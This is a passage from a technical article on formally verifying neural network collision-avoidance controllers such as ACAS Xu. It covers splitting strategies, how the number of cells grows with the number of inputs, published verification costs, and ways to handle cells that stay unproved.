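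The alternative is to split the input that affects the output most. An example is |x₁| + 0.01|x₂| on the same square, with the property that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2.02 for the whole square. Splitting x₁ lowers the bound to 1.02 in both halves, which completes the proof with two cells. Splitting x₂ first lowers it only to 2.01, and both halves must then be split in x₁, so the proof takes four cells. The longest-edge rule may choose either input first because the square's sides are equal.

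A common way to measure an input's effect is to multiply the output's slope with respect to that input by the width of the input's interval. ReluVal takes the slope from bounds on the network's gradient. A verifier that uses linear relaxation can use the coefficient aᵢ in its final expression. But these coefficients can be zero even when the output depends on the inputs. In the relaxed bound for |x₁| + |x₂|, the rising and falling lines cancel, so both coefficients are zero and give no reason to split one input rather than the other. Setting a minimum value for the coefficient solves this problem, because the rule then chooses the longest edge when the slopes are tiny. The MathWorks settings for ACAS Xu use a minimum of 0.01.

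### Uniform grids and adaptive splitting

An engineer could also skip these choices and cut the whole domain into equal small cells from the start. This is simple and easy to run in parallel, but it spends as much effort on regions where the advisory stays the same as on those where it changes.

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) listed the advisories that each of the nine VerticalCAS networks can give in each cell of its input space. Each network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. They started with one cell covering the whole domain and used ReluVal to find the possible advisories. If there was more than one, they split the cell and checked the smaller cells the same way, down to a minimum size. This produced large cells where the advisory is constant and small ones along the decision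 boundaries.

They compared two ways of splitting a cell. "All split" halves every input at once, so a cell with four inputs becomes 16 cells. "Informed split" first runs the network at the cell's corners. If two corners give different advisories, the program can split the cell without calling the verifier, ReluVal. It also uses the corners to choose which inputs to halve, leaving an input whole if the advisory never changes between corners that differ only in that input. If all corners give the same advisory, the program still has to call ReluVal, because another advisory could occur in the interior.

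| Method | Intruder's climb rate fixed | Full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid at the minimum cell size | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| All split | 21.9 s | 2,500.3 s |
| Informed split | 5.5 s | 655.6 s |

On one desktop processor, informed split was about 24 times as fast as the uniform grid on the full problem and nearly four times as fast as all split. The factor of 24 is approximate because the uniform grid's time is extrapolated from the time for a single cell. Part of the gain comes from a shortcut that any splitting method can use. An advisory that is impossible in a cell is impossible in every piece of it, so the program checks each piece only for the advisories that remained possible in the larger cell.

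The gain depends on the network. These networks give the same advisory over large regions, but Katz and colleagues point out that in the worst case every cell splits down to the minimum size, which reproduces the uniform grid. Informed split also scales poorly with the number of inputs, because a cell with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. For networks with many inputs, Katz and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose the split, as ReluVal does.

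α,β-CROWN gains speed in another way. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cells at the same time, according to Li and colleagues, so a rough bound on many small cells may take less time than a precise bound on a few large ones. In 2025 its developers added a way to discard part of a cell. Suppose the linear lower bound on F over the interval [0, 4] is 1 − x. It is positive for every x below 1, so that part needs no further work and the verifier continues with [1, 4]. Kaulen and colleagues report that the addition can cut total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural network controllers. They give no separate figure for ACAS Xu.

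### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Cells have sides parallel to the input axes, but the places where a network bends usually run at an angle. Turning the earlier example by 45 degrees shows the cost:

g(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|

Again each absolute value consists of two ReLUs, and the true maximum on the square is 2. This time linear relaxation gives a bound of 4 on the whole square. With a limit of 2.5 and the longest-edge rule (taking x₁ when the sides are equal), the proof needs 12 cells. With a limit of 2.01, the corner cells must shrink to a width of 1/128. With a limit of exactly 2, the property is still true, but input splitting never finishes because the bound on a corner cell of width w is always 2 + w.

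A verifier can split on the neurons instead. It creates one branch where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and another where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then splits each branch in the same way on x₁ − x₂. In each of the four resulting branches, the network is a linear function: 2x₁, 2x₂, −2x₁ or −2x₂. Each of these is at most 2, which proves even the strictest version of the property.

The order of the splits matters here too. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) illustrates this with a network that computes −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The verifier checks whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If it splits on the first neuron, the inactive branch has x₁ ≤ 0. Since x₂ is never negative, the second neuron is also inactive, so the output is 0 and the verifier can close the branch immediately. If it splits on the second neuron first, neither branch determines the state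 of the first, and it has to split again.

Some existing rules choose the neuron whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero, while others choose the one whose split is expected to tighten the bounds most. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to make this choice in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They tested it on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks and on 3,000 questions about whether one network's advisory stays constant around a given input. Average time fell by between 5.88% and 56.20% compared with Marabou's built-in rules, with the clearest gains on hard instances. Training took about two hours for each of the two sets, so it is worthwhile only if the engineer has many related questions to ask about the same networks, as is the case with a cover.

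Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. When there are many, cutting every side of a cell is impractical, and splitting neurons works better. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time. Input splits add new cells to the cover, but neuron splits are used only within the proof of a single cell, so the finished cover still consists of boxes.

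### When to use a complete verifier

A complete verifier for ReLU networks usually splits neurons or uses an equivalent method, such as mixed-integer programming, which represents each unstable neuron with a yes-or-no variable. In the worst case, the verifier must check 2ᵏ combinations for a cell with k unstable neurons. On the whole domain of an ACAS Xu network, k may be close to 300. In a small cell, most neurons are stable, and k may be small enough for the verifier to find an exact answer.

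This suggests starting with input splits and quickly computed bounds, and calling the complete verifier on a cell when few unstable neurons remain, or when further splits barely improve the bound and tests still find no violation. The second case often means the property holds with almost no margin, as in the example with a limit of exactly 2. Calling the verifier too early wastes time on large, hard problems, while waiting too long makes the loop produce tiny cells that one exact check could have replaced. No general threshold exists, so an engineer would have to time both splitting and the complete verifier on a sample of cells.

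Several tools already work in stages. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first tries random inputs, then increasingly precise over-approximations, and finally an exact analysis. α,β-CROWN can pass smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver after computing tight ranges for the neurons.

The 2026 results on ACAS Xu suggest that a verifier needs both tight bounds and splitting. Of the 139 instances where the property holds, SuperSimple proved 54 using linear relaxation without splitting. Agate, an early-stage tool that combines interval arithmetic with input splitting, proved 85. Five tools that combine tighter bounds with splitting, among them α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, proved all 139, and CORA proved 137. The tools differ in maturity and ran on different hardware, so this is not a controlled comparison.

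The number of unstable neurons can affect how hard a property is to prove more than the function the network computes does. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove. Its developers used it to build a competition benchmark of 120 instances, partly from ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 120, while PyRAT, which had solved every original ACAS Xu instance, solved 94.

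### Why splitting leaves no gaps

Cutting a cell at the point m along one input replaces that input's interval [l, u] with [l, m] in one piece and [m, u] in the other. Both pieces include m, so they share a face and together contain every point of the original cell. If the first cell is the whole operating domain, the cells still make up that whole domain after any number of splits. Both proofs apply to inputs on the shared face, but this overlap is harmless. The program may round m, as long as it stores the same number for both pieces.

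Bisection therefore leaves no gaps, such as the slivers between the curved pieces in Irfan and colleagues' work, as long as the program never discards a piece without reaching a verdict on it.

The recorded splits form a tree. Its root is the operating domain, each branching point stores which input the program cut and where, and each end point holds a cell with its verdict. A reviewer can check that the cover has no gaps by following the tree and confirming that each pair of pieces adds up to the cell above it, without comparing thousands of boxes with each other. The reviewer must also check the proof for each end cell, either by running the bound computation again or by using a second verifier. If the run stops early, the cells still waiting are left unresolved, and the tree shows where they are.

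A proof can fail on the face that two cells share. Suppose the advisory changes from left to right exactly at x = 2, and the program cuts there. The two scores are equal at x = 2, which belongs to both cells, so neither cell passes if the property requires one advisory to score strictly higher than the other. The engineer can allow ties in the property, but then has to check separately how the software chooses between equal scores.

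### Speed on the ACAS Xu benchmark

In 2017, Reluplex ran for about four and a half days on property 1 alone and still did not finish on every network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in the competition within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck, did the same. Each of these tools proved 139 instances and refuted 47.

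With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, the 45 instances of property 1 take at most 87 minutes when run one after another, and the whole benchmark takes at most six hours. The true times are probably much shorter, but the competition no longer rewards speed within the limit. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the three successful tools of 2026 ran on machines with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card. These tools also settled property 7, which covers the whole domain and on which Reluplex had timed out.

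Such tools have become easier to get. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it came second overall in 2026. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the 2026 release of MATLAB, covers all the benchmark's properties.

Most of the benchmark's instances test one chosen box against one fairly lenient rule, so the benchmark does not measure the time for a full cover. A full cover has to settle every part of the domain, including the cells along decision boundaries, where margins are smallest. The total time depends on the time per cell and the number of cells, which can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

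## How the number of cells grows with the number of inputs

A network with five inputs can need thousands of times as many cells as one with three. The growth rate depends on how the engineer splits the input space, how tight the verifier's bounds are, and where in the input space the network's advisory changes.

### Grids and decision boundaries

Dividing the range of each of n inputs into k equal intervals produces a grid of kⁿ cells, because each cell combines one interval from every input. Halving the width of every interval doubles k and multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 8 for three inputs and 32 for five.

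Adaptive splitting avoids most of these cells if only those touching a decision boundary need the finest width. In a domain with n dimensions, a boundary is a surface with n − 1 dimensions, such as a curve in a square or a sheet in a cube. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a flat boundary perpendicular to one input's axis passes through a single layer of kⁿ⁻¹ cells of width 1/k. A slanted, curved or folded boundary touches about C times as many, where C depends on the boundary's size and shape but hardly on k.

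The larger cells on either side add little to the total. Under the all-split rule, each round turns every cell that touches the boundary into 2ⁿ pieces. With the flat boundary, half of the pieces touch it and need another split, while the verifier can prove the other half. The number of boundary cells therefore grows by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹ per round. With two or more inputs, the last few rounds dominate, and the whole cover has between two and three times C·kⁿ⁻¹ cells. (With one input, the boundary is a point and each round adds the same number of cells, so the total grows only with the logarithm of k.)

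For k = 100 and C = 1, the counts are as follows.

| | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid, kⁿ | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Cells touching the boundary, kⁿ⁻¹ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| All cells after adaptive splitting | about 23,000 | about 210 million |

At one millisecond per cell on one processor, checking the uniform grid with five inputs would take 116 days, and checking the adaptive cover would take about two and a half days.

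A property that requires a constant advisory can't hold in a cell that the boundary crosses, however small the cell is. Each of these cells has volume 1/kⁿ, so together they occupy about C/k of the domain. To reduce this unresolved share from 10% to 1%, k must grow tenfold, which means 100 times as many cells with three inputs and 10,000 times as many with five.

The estimate assumes that the verifier fails only on the boundary. In practice it also fails nearby, where the two best scores are close and its bounds are too loose to separate them. If the error in the bounds shrinks in proportion to the cell's width, and the gap between the scores widens steadily with distance from the boundary, the failed cells form a band a fixed number of cells thick. This raises C but leaves the exponent at n − 1.

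If two scores are nearly equal throughout a whole region, every cell in it has to shrink, and the number of cells there grows like kⁿ again. ACAS Xu has such regions. According to *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, the table gives different advisories nearly equal scores when the intruder is very close. DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, failed mostly where the scores were close.

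An input also adds fewer cells if the boundary barely depends on it. If the advisory is the same at every intruder speed, the speed range doesn't need to be split, and a splitting rule that detects this needs only as many cells for a five-input network as it would for four inputs.

### When loose bounds multiply the cells

Even a function with no decision boundary can need exponentially many cells if the bounds are poor. The earlier two-input example, |x₁| + |x₂|, extends to any number of inputs:

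f(x₁, …, xₙ) = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|, with every xᵢ between −1 and 1

Each absolute value is again the sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). The true maximum is n, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds n + 0.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds each absolute value by 2 if the cell contains both positive and negative values of xᵢ, and by 1 after a cut at zero separates them. After cuts in s of the inputs, the bound is 2n − s. This is below n + 0.5 only when s = n, so the proof has to cut every input and ends with 2ⁿ cells. It takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 bound computations, including those for the larger cells that failed. Linear relaxation bounds each pair of ReLUs by exactly 1 without any cut, so its bound is n and one cell is enough.

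| Inputs | Cells with interval arithmetic | Bound computations | Cells with linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 1 |

The number of cells also depends on the margin. If the limit were 1.5n instead of n + 0.5, interval arithmetic would need to cut only half of the inputs, and 20 inputs would need 1,024 cells instead of a million. Linear relaxation doesn't always do this well. For example, it needed many cells for the two-input function turned by 45 degrees.

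### A proved limit on the number of cells

An upper limit on the number of cells follows from a volume argument in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026). The paper uses the argument to check Lyapunov functions, which must decrease over time to show that a controller keeps a system stable. The argument applies to any function F with a Lipschitz constant K, meaning that moving a distance d changes F by at most K·d. The property to prove is that F ≥ 0 throughout a box of volume V.

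1. The value at a cell's centre, minus K times the distance from the centre to a corner, is a lower bound on F in the cell.
2. Every cut halves a cell's volume, so after m cuts the volume is V/2ᵐ.
3. Cutting the longest edge each time keeps the cells from becoming thin. The longest side is never more than r times the shortest, where r is 2 or the ratio in the original box, whichever is larger.
4. A cell with a small volume is therefore small in every direction. Its centre lies within (√n/2) · r · volume^(1/n) of its corners.

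If F is at least δ everywhere, a cell passes once K times this distance is no more than δ. Solving for the volume gives

P = V · (√n · K · r / 2δ)ⁿ.

The procedure ends after at most log₂ P rounds of cuts, rounded up, and examines at most a small multiple of P cells. The number of cells therefore grows like (1/δ)ⁿ in the worst case, as it does for a uniform grid.

Wei and colleagues also prove a better limit for smooth functions. If the verifier uses the slope of F at the centre, the remaining error depends on the square of the cell's width, and the exponent falls from n to n/2:

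P′ = V · (n · H · r² / 4δ)^(n/2),

where H limits the second derivatives. For a box with V = 1, r = 2, K = H = 1 and δ = 0.01, P is about 5.2 million for three inputs and 559 billion for five, while P′ is about 5,200 and 5.6 million.

The first limit holds for the difference between two scores of a ReLU network, because that difference has a Lipschitz constant. The second limit does not hold, because a ReLU has no second derivative where it bends. Neither limit applies at a decision boundary, where the margin between the two best scores is zero.

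These are worst cases, and a real run may need far fewer cells. Still, the times Wei and colleagues measured rise steeply. On one graphics card, checking the decrease condition for their two-layer functions took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables, 1.3 seconds for a system with three, 13 seconds for a cart and pole with four, 506 seconds for a quadrotor with six, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. The systems also differ in other ways, so these times do not isolate the effect of the number of variables.

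The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks is about the worst case across all networks and properties. It doesn't imply a minimum number of cells for any particular network, and a controller with few inputs can be much easier to verify.

### Published counts

Researchers have reported cell counts for several collision-avoidance systems.

| System and study | What the cells divide | Cells | Queries | Computing time |
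|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer | relative altitude (380 intervals), ownship climb rate (43), τ (40) | 653,600 | 52.5 million | 5.54 CPU-hours |
| HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer | two position coordinates, relative heading (360) | 74.1 million | 14.8 billion | 227 CPU-hours |
| ACAS Xu, *Towards Certification* | distance, bearing, relative heading | 304,000 | not reported | 48 to 63 hours, depending on network design |
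| The same, with both speeds free | all five inputs | 36.8 million | not run | not run |
| ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues | starting position on a circle (629), relative heading (316) | 198,764 at the start | not reported | about 12 days on 24 cores |
| ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran | collision states, including both speeds | 1,267,200 | not reported | stopped within a minute, at the first collision |

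In the two studies by Julian and Kochenderfer, a cell is a set of inputs for a single decision, and a query checks whether one network can give one advisory for some input in that cell. The same cells serve nine networks with nine advisories each for VerticalCAS, and 40 networks with five advisories each for HorizontalCAS. The computing time covers only finding the possible advisories for each cell, not the later proof over whole encounters.

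VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS both have three inputs that vary continuously, but HorizontalCAS has 113 times as many cells. The difference is entirely due to resolution, since the cell counts correspond to about 420 intervals per input for HorizontalCAS and 87 for VerticalCAS. HorizontalCAS required 282 times as many queries but only 41 times as much computing time, because its average query took about 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for VerticalCAS.

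The VerticalCAS cells also cover only about a sixth of the table's combinations of altitude and climb rate. They extend to 3,000 ft above and below the ownship and to climb rates of 2,500 ft per minute, while the table extends to 8,000 ft and 6,000 ft per minute.

*Towards Certification* tests whether the network agrees with the table, using cells that follow the table's grid. The number of cells therefore depends on how finely the designers of ACAS Xu stored their scores, not on how the network behaves between the stored points. The paper gives the five-input count as "36,784.10⁶", which almost certainly means 36.784 million, written with a French decimal comma, rather than 36.8 billion. Eleven intervals for each speed would give exactly that number, since 304,000 × 11 × 11 = 36,784,000. A count of 36.8 billion is also impossible because this kind of grid cannot have more cells than the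 table has states, which is about 120 million.

Even with the smaller figure, letting the speeds vary multiplies the number of cells by 121. At the same average time per cell, 48 to 63 hours would become eight to ten months. It could take longer, since cells that span a range of speeds have looser bounds.

Clavière and colleagues divided the starting conditions into cells. The intruder started on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship, and each cell combined an 80 ft arc of that circle with a range of headings 0.01 radians wide. They tested each cell by following the encounter for up to 20 seconds, with the network making a decision every second. If a cell failed, they split it into eight by halving it in x, y and heading, and they split any failing piece at most once more. One starting cell could therefore become 64, and the whole set could grow to 12.7 million.

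Checking intruders that approached from the left or right took about 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft of the circle, while most other directions took 1,000 seconds or less. If all 24 cores were busy throughout, the average starting cell took about two minutes of processor time. An average HorizontalCAS cell took about 0.3 milliseconds for each network.

Bak and Tran divide the states in which a collision has already happened into cells, and work backwards to see whether any flight could have led there. They have 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 cells, where the factors are for the ownship's position, its speed, the intruder's speed, the ownship's heading, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are closing vertically. Position needs only four cells because aircraft in a collision are within 500 ft of each other. Covering the full range of 60,760 ft with squares of the same size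 would take about 46,000.

This small count leaves out the states that the program visits as it searches backward in time. The search from a single cell can be long, and the slowest in a later run took 63 seconds. For that run, Bak and Tran halved the intervals for both position coordinates and both speeds, which would have multiplied the full count by 2⁴, to 20.3 million. But they limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, which left 3.7 million cells to check. The check took 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors.

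With both speeds fixed at the HorizontalCAS values, Bak and Tran needed 38,400 cells and 60.6 seconds on the same machine, or about two processor-hours. They compare this with the 227 hours for HorizontalCAS, although their networks are larger. Their time is shorter partly because they prove a different result, which applies only to a system that rounds its inputs before running the network.

A larger cell can also take longer to verify than a smaller one. Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged every HorizontalCAS cell to allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance. The number of cells stayed the same, but the queries took about 100 times as long.

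### Fixing inputs and using symmetry

Holding an input constant removes its factor from the cell count, and most of the studies in the table hold both speeds constant. If the HorizontalCAS networks also took the two speeds as inputs, and the engineer cut the ACAS Xu speed ranges into intervals of 100 ft/s, the cover would have 11 × 12 = 132 times as many cells. If each query took the same time as before, the 227 hours would become almost 30,000, or 3.4 years on one processor. With intervals of 10 ft/s, the queries would take about 340 years.

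Fixing inputs at single values limits the proof to a slice of the domain. *Towards Certification* sets the ownship's speed to 438 ft/s and the intruder's to 414 ft/s, on the grounds that this is the worst case "most of the time" and that decisions at lower speeds are similar. But a network that takes speed as an input can give a different advisory at an ownship speed of 439 ft/s, which the cells don't cover. Because two of the five inputs are fixed, the cells have zero volume in the full domain.

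The HorizontalCAS networks don't take speed as an input, so the list of advisories for each cell is valid at every speed. Speed still matters in the proof over whole encounters, which Julian and Kochenderfer could not complete when the intruder was as fast as the ownship.

Symmetry can reduce the number of cells without reducing the domain. Eight quantities describe two aircraft in two dimensions: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. The network's inputs describe position and heading only in relative terms, so moving or turning the whole scene doesn't change them. Bak and Tran therefore place the intruder at the origin and have it fly due east, which removes three of the eight quantities without any approximation. With 100 intervals each, those three would have multiplied the number of cells by a million.

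Mirror symmetry saves much less, because it can only halve the number of cells. An encounter with an intruder on the left is the reflection of one with an intruder on the right, so a proof for one side covers the other if the controller is exactly symmetrical. Training does not guarantee exact symmetry. Clavière and colleagues found that their results were roughly symmetrical, but they still ran both sides. The designer could enforce exact symmetry by reflecting every left-hand encounter before running the network and then reversing the advisory. Cutting the number of intervals on each of five inputs by a seventh would reduce the number of cells by about as much.

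Choosing coordinates that match the domain can reduce the number of pieces at each split by a similar amount. In the work of Clavière and colleagues, the starting positions lie on a circle, so a single angle describes them. Halving the ranges of that angle and the heading would produce four pieces instead of eight, and two rounds would produce 16 instead of 64. The program could still draw a box in x and y around each arc before the simulation.

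### Concentrating on the states that matter

Cells can also be larger where the choice of advisory matters little. Julian and Kochenderfer used narrow altitude intervals near the ownship's height and wider ones farther away. For HorizontalCAS, they used small cells around the collision zone and along the paths that lead to it. They chose these sizes by hand before running the verifier and left an automatic method to future work.

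Coarse cells tend to contain several possible advisories, and a later proof has to assume the network may give any of them anywhere in the cell. This can introduce encounters that could never happen and make a safe system look unsafe. Such errors are tolerable in distant cells, though. Julian and Kochenderfer could still prove safety for encounters that began with the intruder just outside a circle of radius 6,800 ft, centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship. That circle covers less than 2% of the area within the sensing range of 50,000 ft.

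The designers of the ACAS Xu table used the same idea. Julian and colleagues report that removing states where the scores vary smoothly reduced the raw table 180-fold. An attempt to exploit the table's symmetry could not shrink it enough without harming performance.

Tighter bounds also allow larger cells, but each cell takes more computation. In the method of Wei and colleagues, using the slope takes roughly n times as much computation per cell as using only the value at the centre, and using second derivatives takes roughly n² times as much. The extra computation is worthwhile when it halves the exponent. Running exact methods on every cell is harder to justify. In *Towards Certification*, DeepPoly processed the 304,000 cells in about 15 minutes, while Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, needed two to three days for the cells DeepPoly left unresolved.

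An engineer can skip a cell if the equations of motion show that no decision made in it can cause a collision. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested this on a simplified game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal, constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. One aircraft, the intruder, tries to hit the other, the ownship, which can accelerate slightly harder. The ownship's controller is a small network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained by trial and error in simulation.

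Genin and colleagues sort the states of the game into four kinds, assuming that the intruder always makes the worst possible move:

- **Safeable:** whatever the ownship does now, it can still avoid the intruder at the next step.
- **Critical:** it can still avoid the intruder at the next step, but only if it chooses a suitable action now.
- **Unsafe:** no action now guarantees that it can avoid the intruder at the next step.
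- **Fail:** a collision is happening or is unavoidable.

(Julian and colleagues used "safeable" for an advisory, while here it describes a state.)

The network needs checking only in critical states. From a safeable state, every action leads to another safeable state or to a critical one. From a critical state, a suitable action also leads to a state of one of these two kinds. So if the network chooses a suitable action in every critical state, an encounter that starts in a safeable or critical state never becomes unsafe.

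The grid had 23.2 million cells over relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until horizontal conflict. Only 185,000 of them were critical, which made the verification task 125 times smaller. Genin and colleagues found these cells by calculating which accelerations would let the aircraft pass safely above or below each other. The limits on these accelerations are nonlinear, so the team replaced each limit with a constant in each cell, chosen so that no critical state was missed.

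The solver proved 21,400 of the critical cells safe and found a violation in more than 90% of the others. Random sampling would have missed many of these failures, since only 9.9% of sampled encounters entered a critical cell.

Checking only the critical cells relies on the motion model. If a real intruder can accelerate harder than the model allows, some of the skipped cells are critical, and nobody has checked the network there. Skipping cells also slows the growth in their number less than adaptive splitting does, because the critical region has a thickness that doesn't depend on cell size. That thickness is set by how much the situation can worsen in one time step. Once the cells are much thinner than that, halving their width again multiplies the number of critical cells by 2ⁿ for n inputs, as in the full grid.

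## Handling cells that remain unproved

Adaptive splitting and skipping non-critical cells save work, but a run still usually ends with some cells unproved. The remedy depends on why the proof failed. For example, more computing time can help prove a cell whose bounds are too loose, but not one where the network actually gives a bad advisory.

### Finding out why a proof failed

| Cause | How to recognise it | What can help |
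|---|---|---|
| Real violation | the network breaks the property when it runs on an input from the cell | a different network, or a fallback for that cell |
| Loose bounds | no violation turns up, and the bound improves with every split | more splits, tighter bounds or a complete verifier |
| Decision boundary | tests inside the cell give different advisories, and at least one piece fails after every split | a property that allows more than one advisory |
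| Tie | the two best scores differ by no more than rounding error | a stated rule for choosing between equal scores |
| Timeout | a complete verifier reaches its limit without a verdict | more time, more processors or smaller cells |

A reported violation may be false. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a rounding bug made Reluplex report violations on two ACAS Xu networks that were safe. Running the network on the reported input shows whether the violation is real.

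Loose bounds can account for nearly all failed proofs. Property 4, which covers an intruder close ahead that is flying away but more slowly than the controlled aircraft, holds on 42 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. *NNV* (2020) reports that a method using zonotopes (boxes with slanted sides) proved it on only one network, and an abstract-domain method, a form of linear relaxation, proved it on none. A method using approximate star sets, which track more of the linear relations between neurons, proved it on 32 and was 625 times as fast as Reluplex.

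An engineer can often recognise loose bounds by comparing the verifier's lower bound on the margin between two scores with the smallest margin at any tested input. For example, if the bound is −3 and the smallest tested margin is 2, the true minimum lies between them. If halving the cell raises the bound to −0.5 and the tested margins stay near 2, one or two more splits will probably complete the proof. If denser testing instead brings the smallest margin down towards zero, the cell probably contains a boundary or a tie, and further splits will help little.

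Scores are equal along every decision boundary and can be nearly equal throughout a region, as in the ACAS Xu table when the intruder is very close. The advisory may then depend on how the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. To rule this out, the property can require the best score to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error. A proof then also holds for the computer's rounded arithmetic, and cells where rounding could change the advisory stay unproved.

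### Cells on a decision boundary

Splitting alone can't prove a cell that contains a boundary between two advisories if the property requires a single advisory throughout each cell. These boundaries are usually slanted or curved, so no cut follows one exactly, and at least one piece still contains both advisories. The violation the verifier reports is real, but it may not be a fault in the network, since the advisory has to change somewhere.

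The agreement property in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* avoids this problem by allowing any advisory that the table stores at a corner of the cell. Suppose a table with one input stores left, left, right and right at grid points 0, 1, 2 and 3. The cell from 1 to 2 has left at one end and right at the other, so the network may switch between them anywhere inside it. The verifier only has to prove that the other three advisories never occur there. But if the network switches at 0.9, the cell from 0 to 1 fails, because both of its ends store left and the network advises right between 0.9 and 1.

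The 13% of cells with mixed corners can pass only because of the corner rule, since no network could match the table at every corner of such a cell and also give a single advisory inside it.

A mixed cell can still fail because the bounds are loose, in which case splitting it helps. The new corners lie between grid points, where the table has no entries, so each piece should keep the original cell's list of allowed advisories. If the program instead assigned each new corner the advisory of the nearest grid point, the lists would shrink with every split until the network had to switch advisories exactly halfway between grid points.

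### Splitting further and computing for longer

The easiest remedy is to keep splitting cells down to a stated minimum width. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* does this in an example that fixes the distance at 15,000 ft and both speeds, and lets the two angles take all possible values. For each cell, the program finds the network's advisory at the centre and tries to prove that the network gives the same advisory throughout the cell. If the proof fails, the program splits the cell, down to a width of about 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees). Cells that still fail at that width remain unproved.

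After processing 45,565 cells, the program had proved a constant advisory on 99.0% of the slice. The remaining 1% contains the decision boundaries. By the estimates in the previous section, halving the minimum width would roughly halve this remainder and double the number of cells. With all five inputs free, halving the remainder would take about 16 times as many cells.

The unproved cells outline the regions where each advisory applies, which can reveal odd behaviour. In this slice, they enclose a small region where the network advises a strong right turn, between areas where it advises a weak right turn and "clear of conflict". MathWorks warns that the network may not be trustworthy there. Cells inside the region can still pass because the property only requires the advisory to be constant, not correct.

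The next step is to run a complete verifier on the remaining cells, with more time and computing power if necessary. Irfan and colleagues ran Marabou on 36,375 boxes with four threads and a 20-minute limit. It finished 36,277 of them, with a median time of three seconds. Another 95 finished with eight threads and a two-hour limit, and the last three took up to 45 minutes on 96 threads. Their networks have 150 hidden neurons, half as many as the ACAS Xu networks, whose hardest cells may take much longer.

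### Retraining and repair

If a cell contains a real violation, more computing will not prove it safe, and the engineer may have to change the network. Retraining can also make the remaining proofs easier. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023) gives later results for the cells of *Towards Certification*, both with fixed speeds and with all five inputs free to vary.

| Networks | Proved, three inputs | Time | Proved, five inputs | Time |
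|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 254,670 (84%) | 5 days | not reported | over a year |
| Adversarially trained | 286,023 (94%) | 17 hours | 34,352,549 (93.4%) | 29 days |
| Trained with DEEL-LIP | 280,000 (92%) | 26 minutes | 34,173,698 (92.9%) | 3 days |

The five-input percentages match a total of 36.784 million cells, which confirms the earlier reading of the ambiguous figure in *Towards Certification*.

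Adversarial training adds slightly altered inputs to the training data, chosen because the network currently gives the wrong answer on them. DEEL-LIP is a software library for building networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which restricts how quickly their scores can change as the inputs change. A verifier can then bound the scores tightly across a cell, which probably explains why these networks took 26 minutes instead of five days. A strict limit also makes it harder for a network to reproduce sudden jumps in the table. According to *Towards Certification*, the scores rise quickly from 0 to 15,000 when the intruder is within 5,000 ft.

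Repair methods adjust an existing network to remove known violations, without training a new one. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) cites ACAS Xu as an example of such violations, because its compressed networks have unsafe regions that the original table lacks.

A single weight can affect the scores in many cells, so after retraining or repair the engineer has to prove every cell again, including those that passed before. If the decision boundaries have moved only slightly, the program can reuse the old tree of splits, starting from its end cells and skipping the larger cells that failed.

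### Keeping part of the table as a safety net

*Towards Certification* presents a controller designed to work even when some cells remain unproved. Before flight, the verifier identifies the cells where the network provably agrees with the table. For all other cells, the controller keeps the relevant part of the table, called the safety net. In flight, a check module finds the cell that contains the current encounter. If that cell belongs to the safety net, the controller uses the table entries. Otherwise, it runs the network.

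Refuted and unresolved cells get the same treatment, so a failed proof uses more memory but doesn't reduce safety. The engineer doesn't need to find out why each cell failed unless they want to make the safety net smaller.

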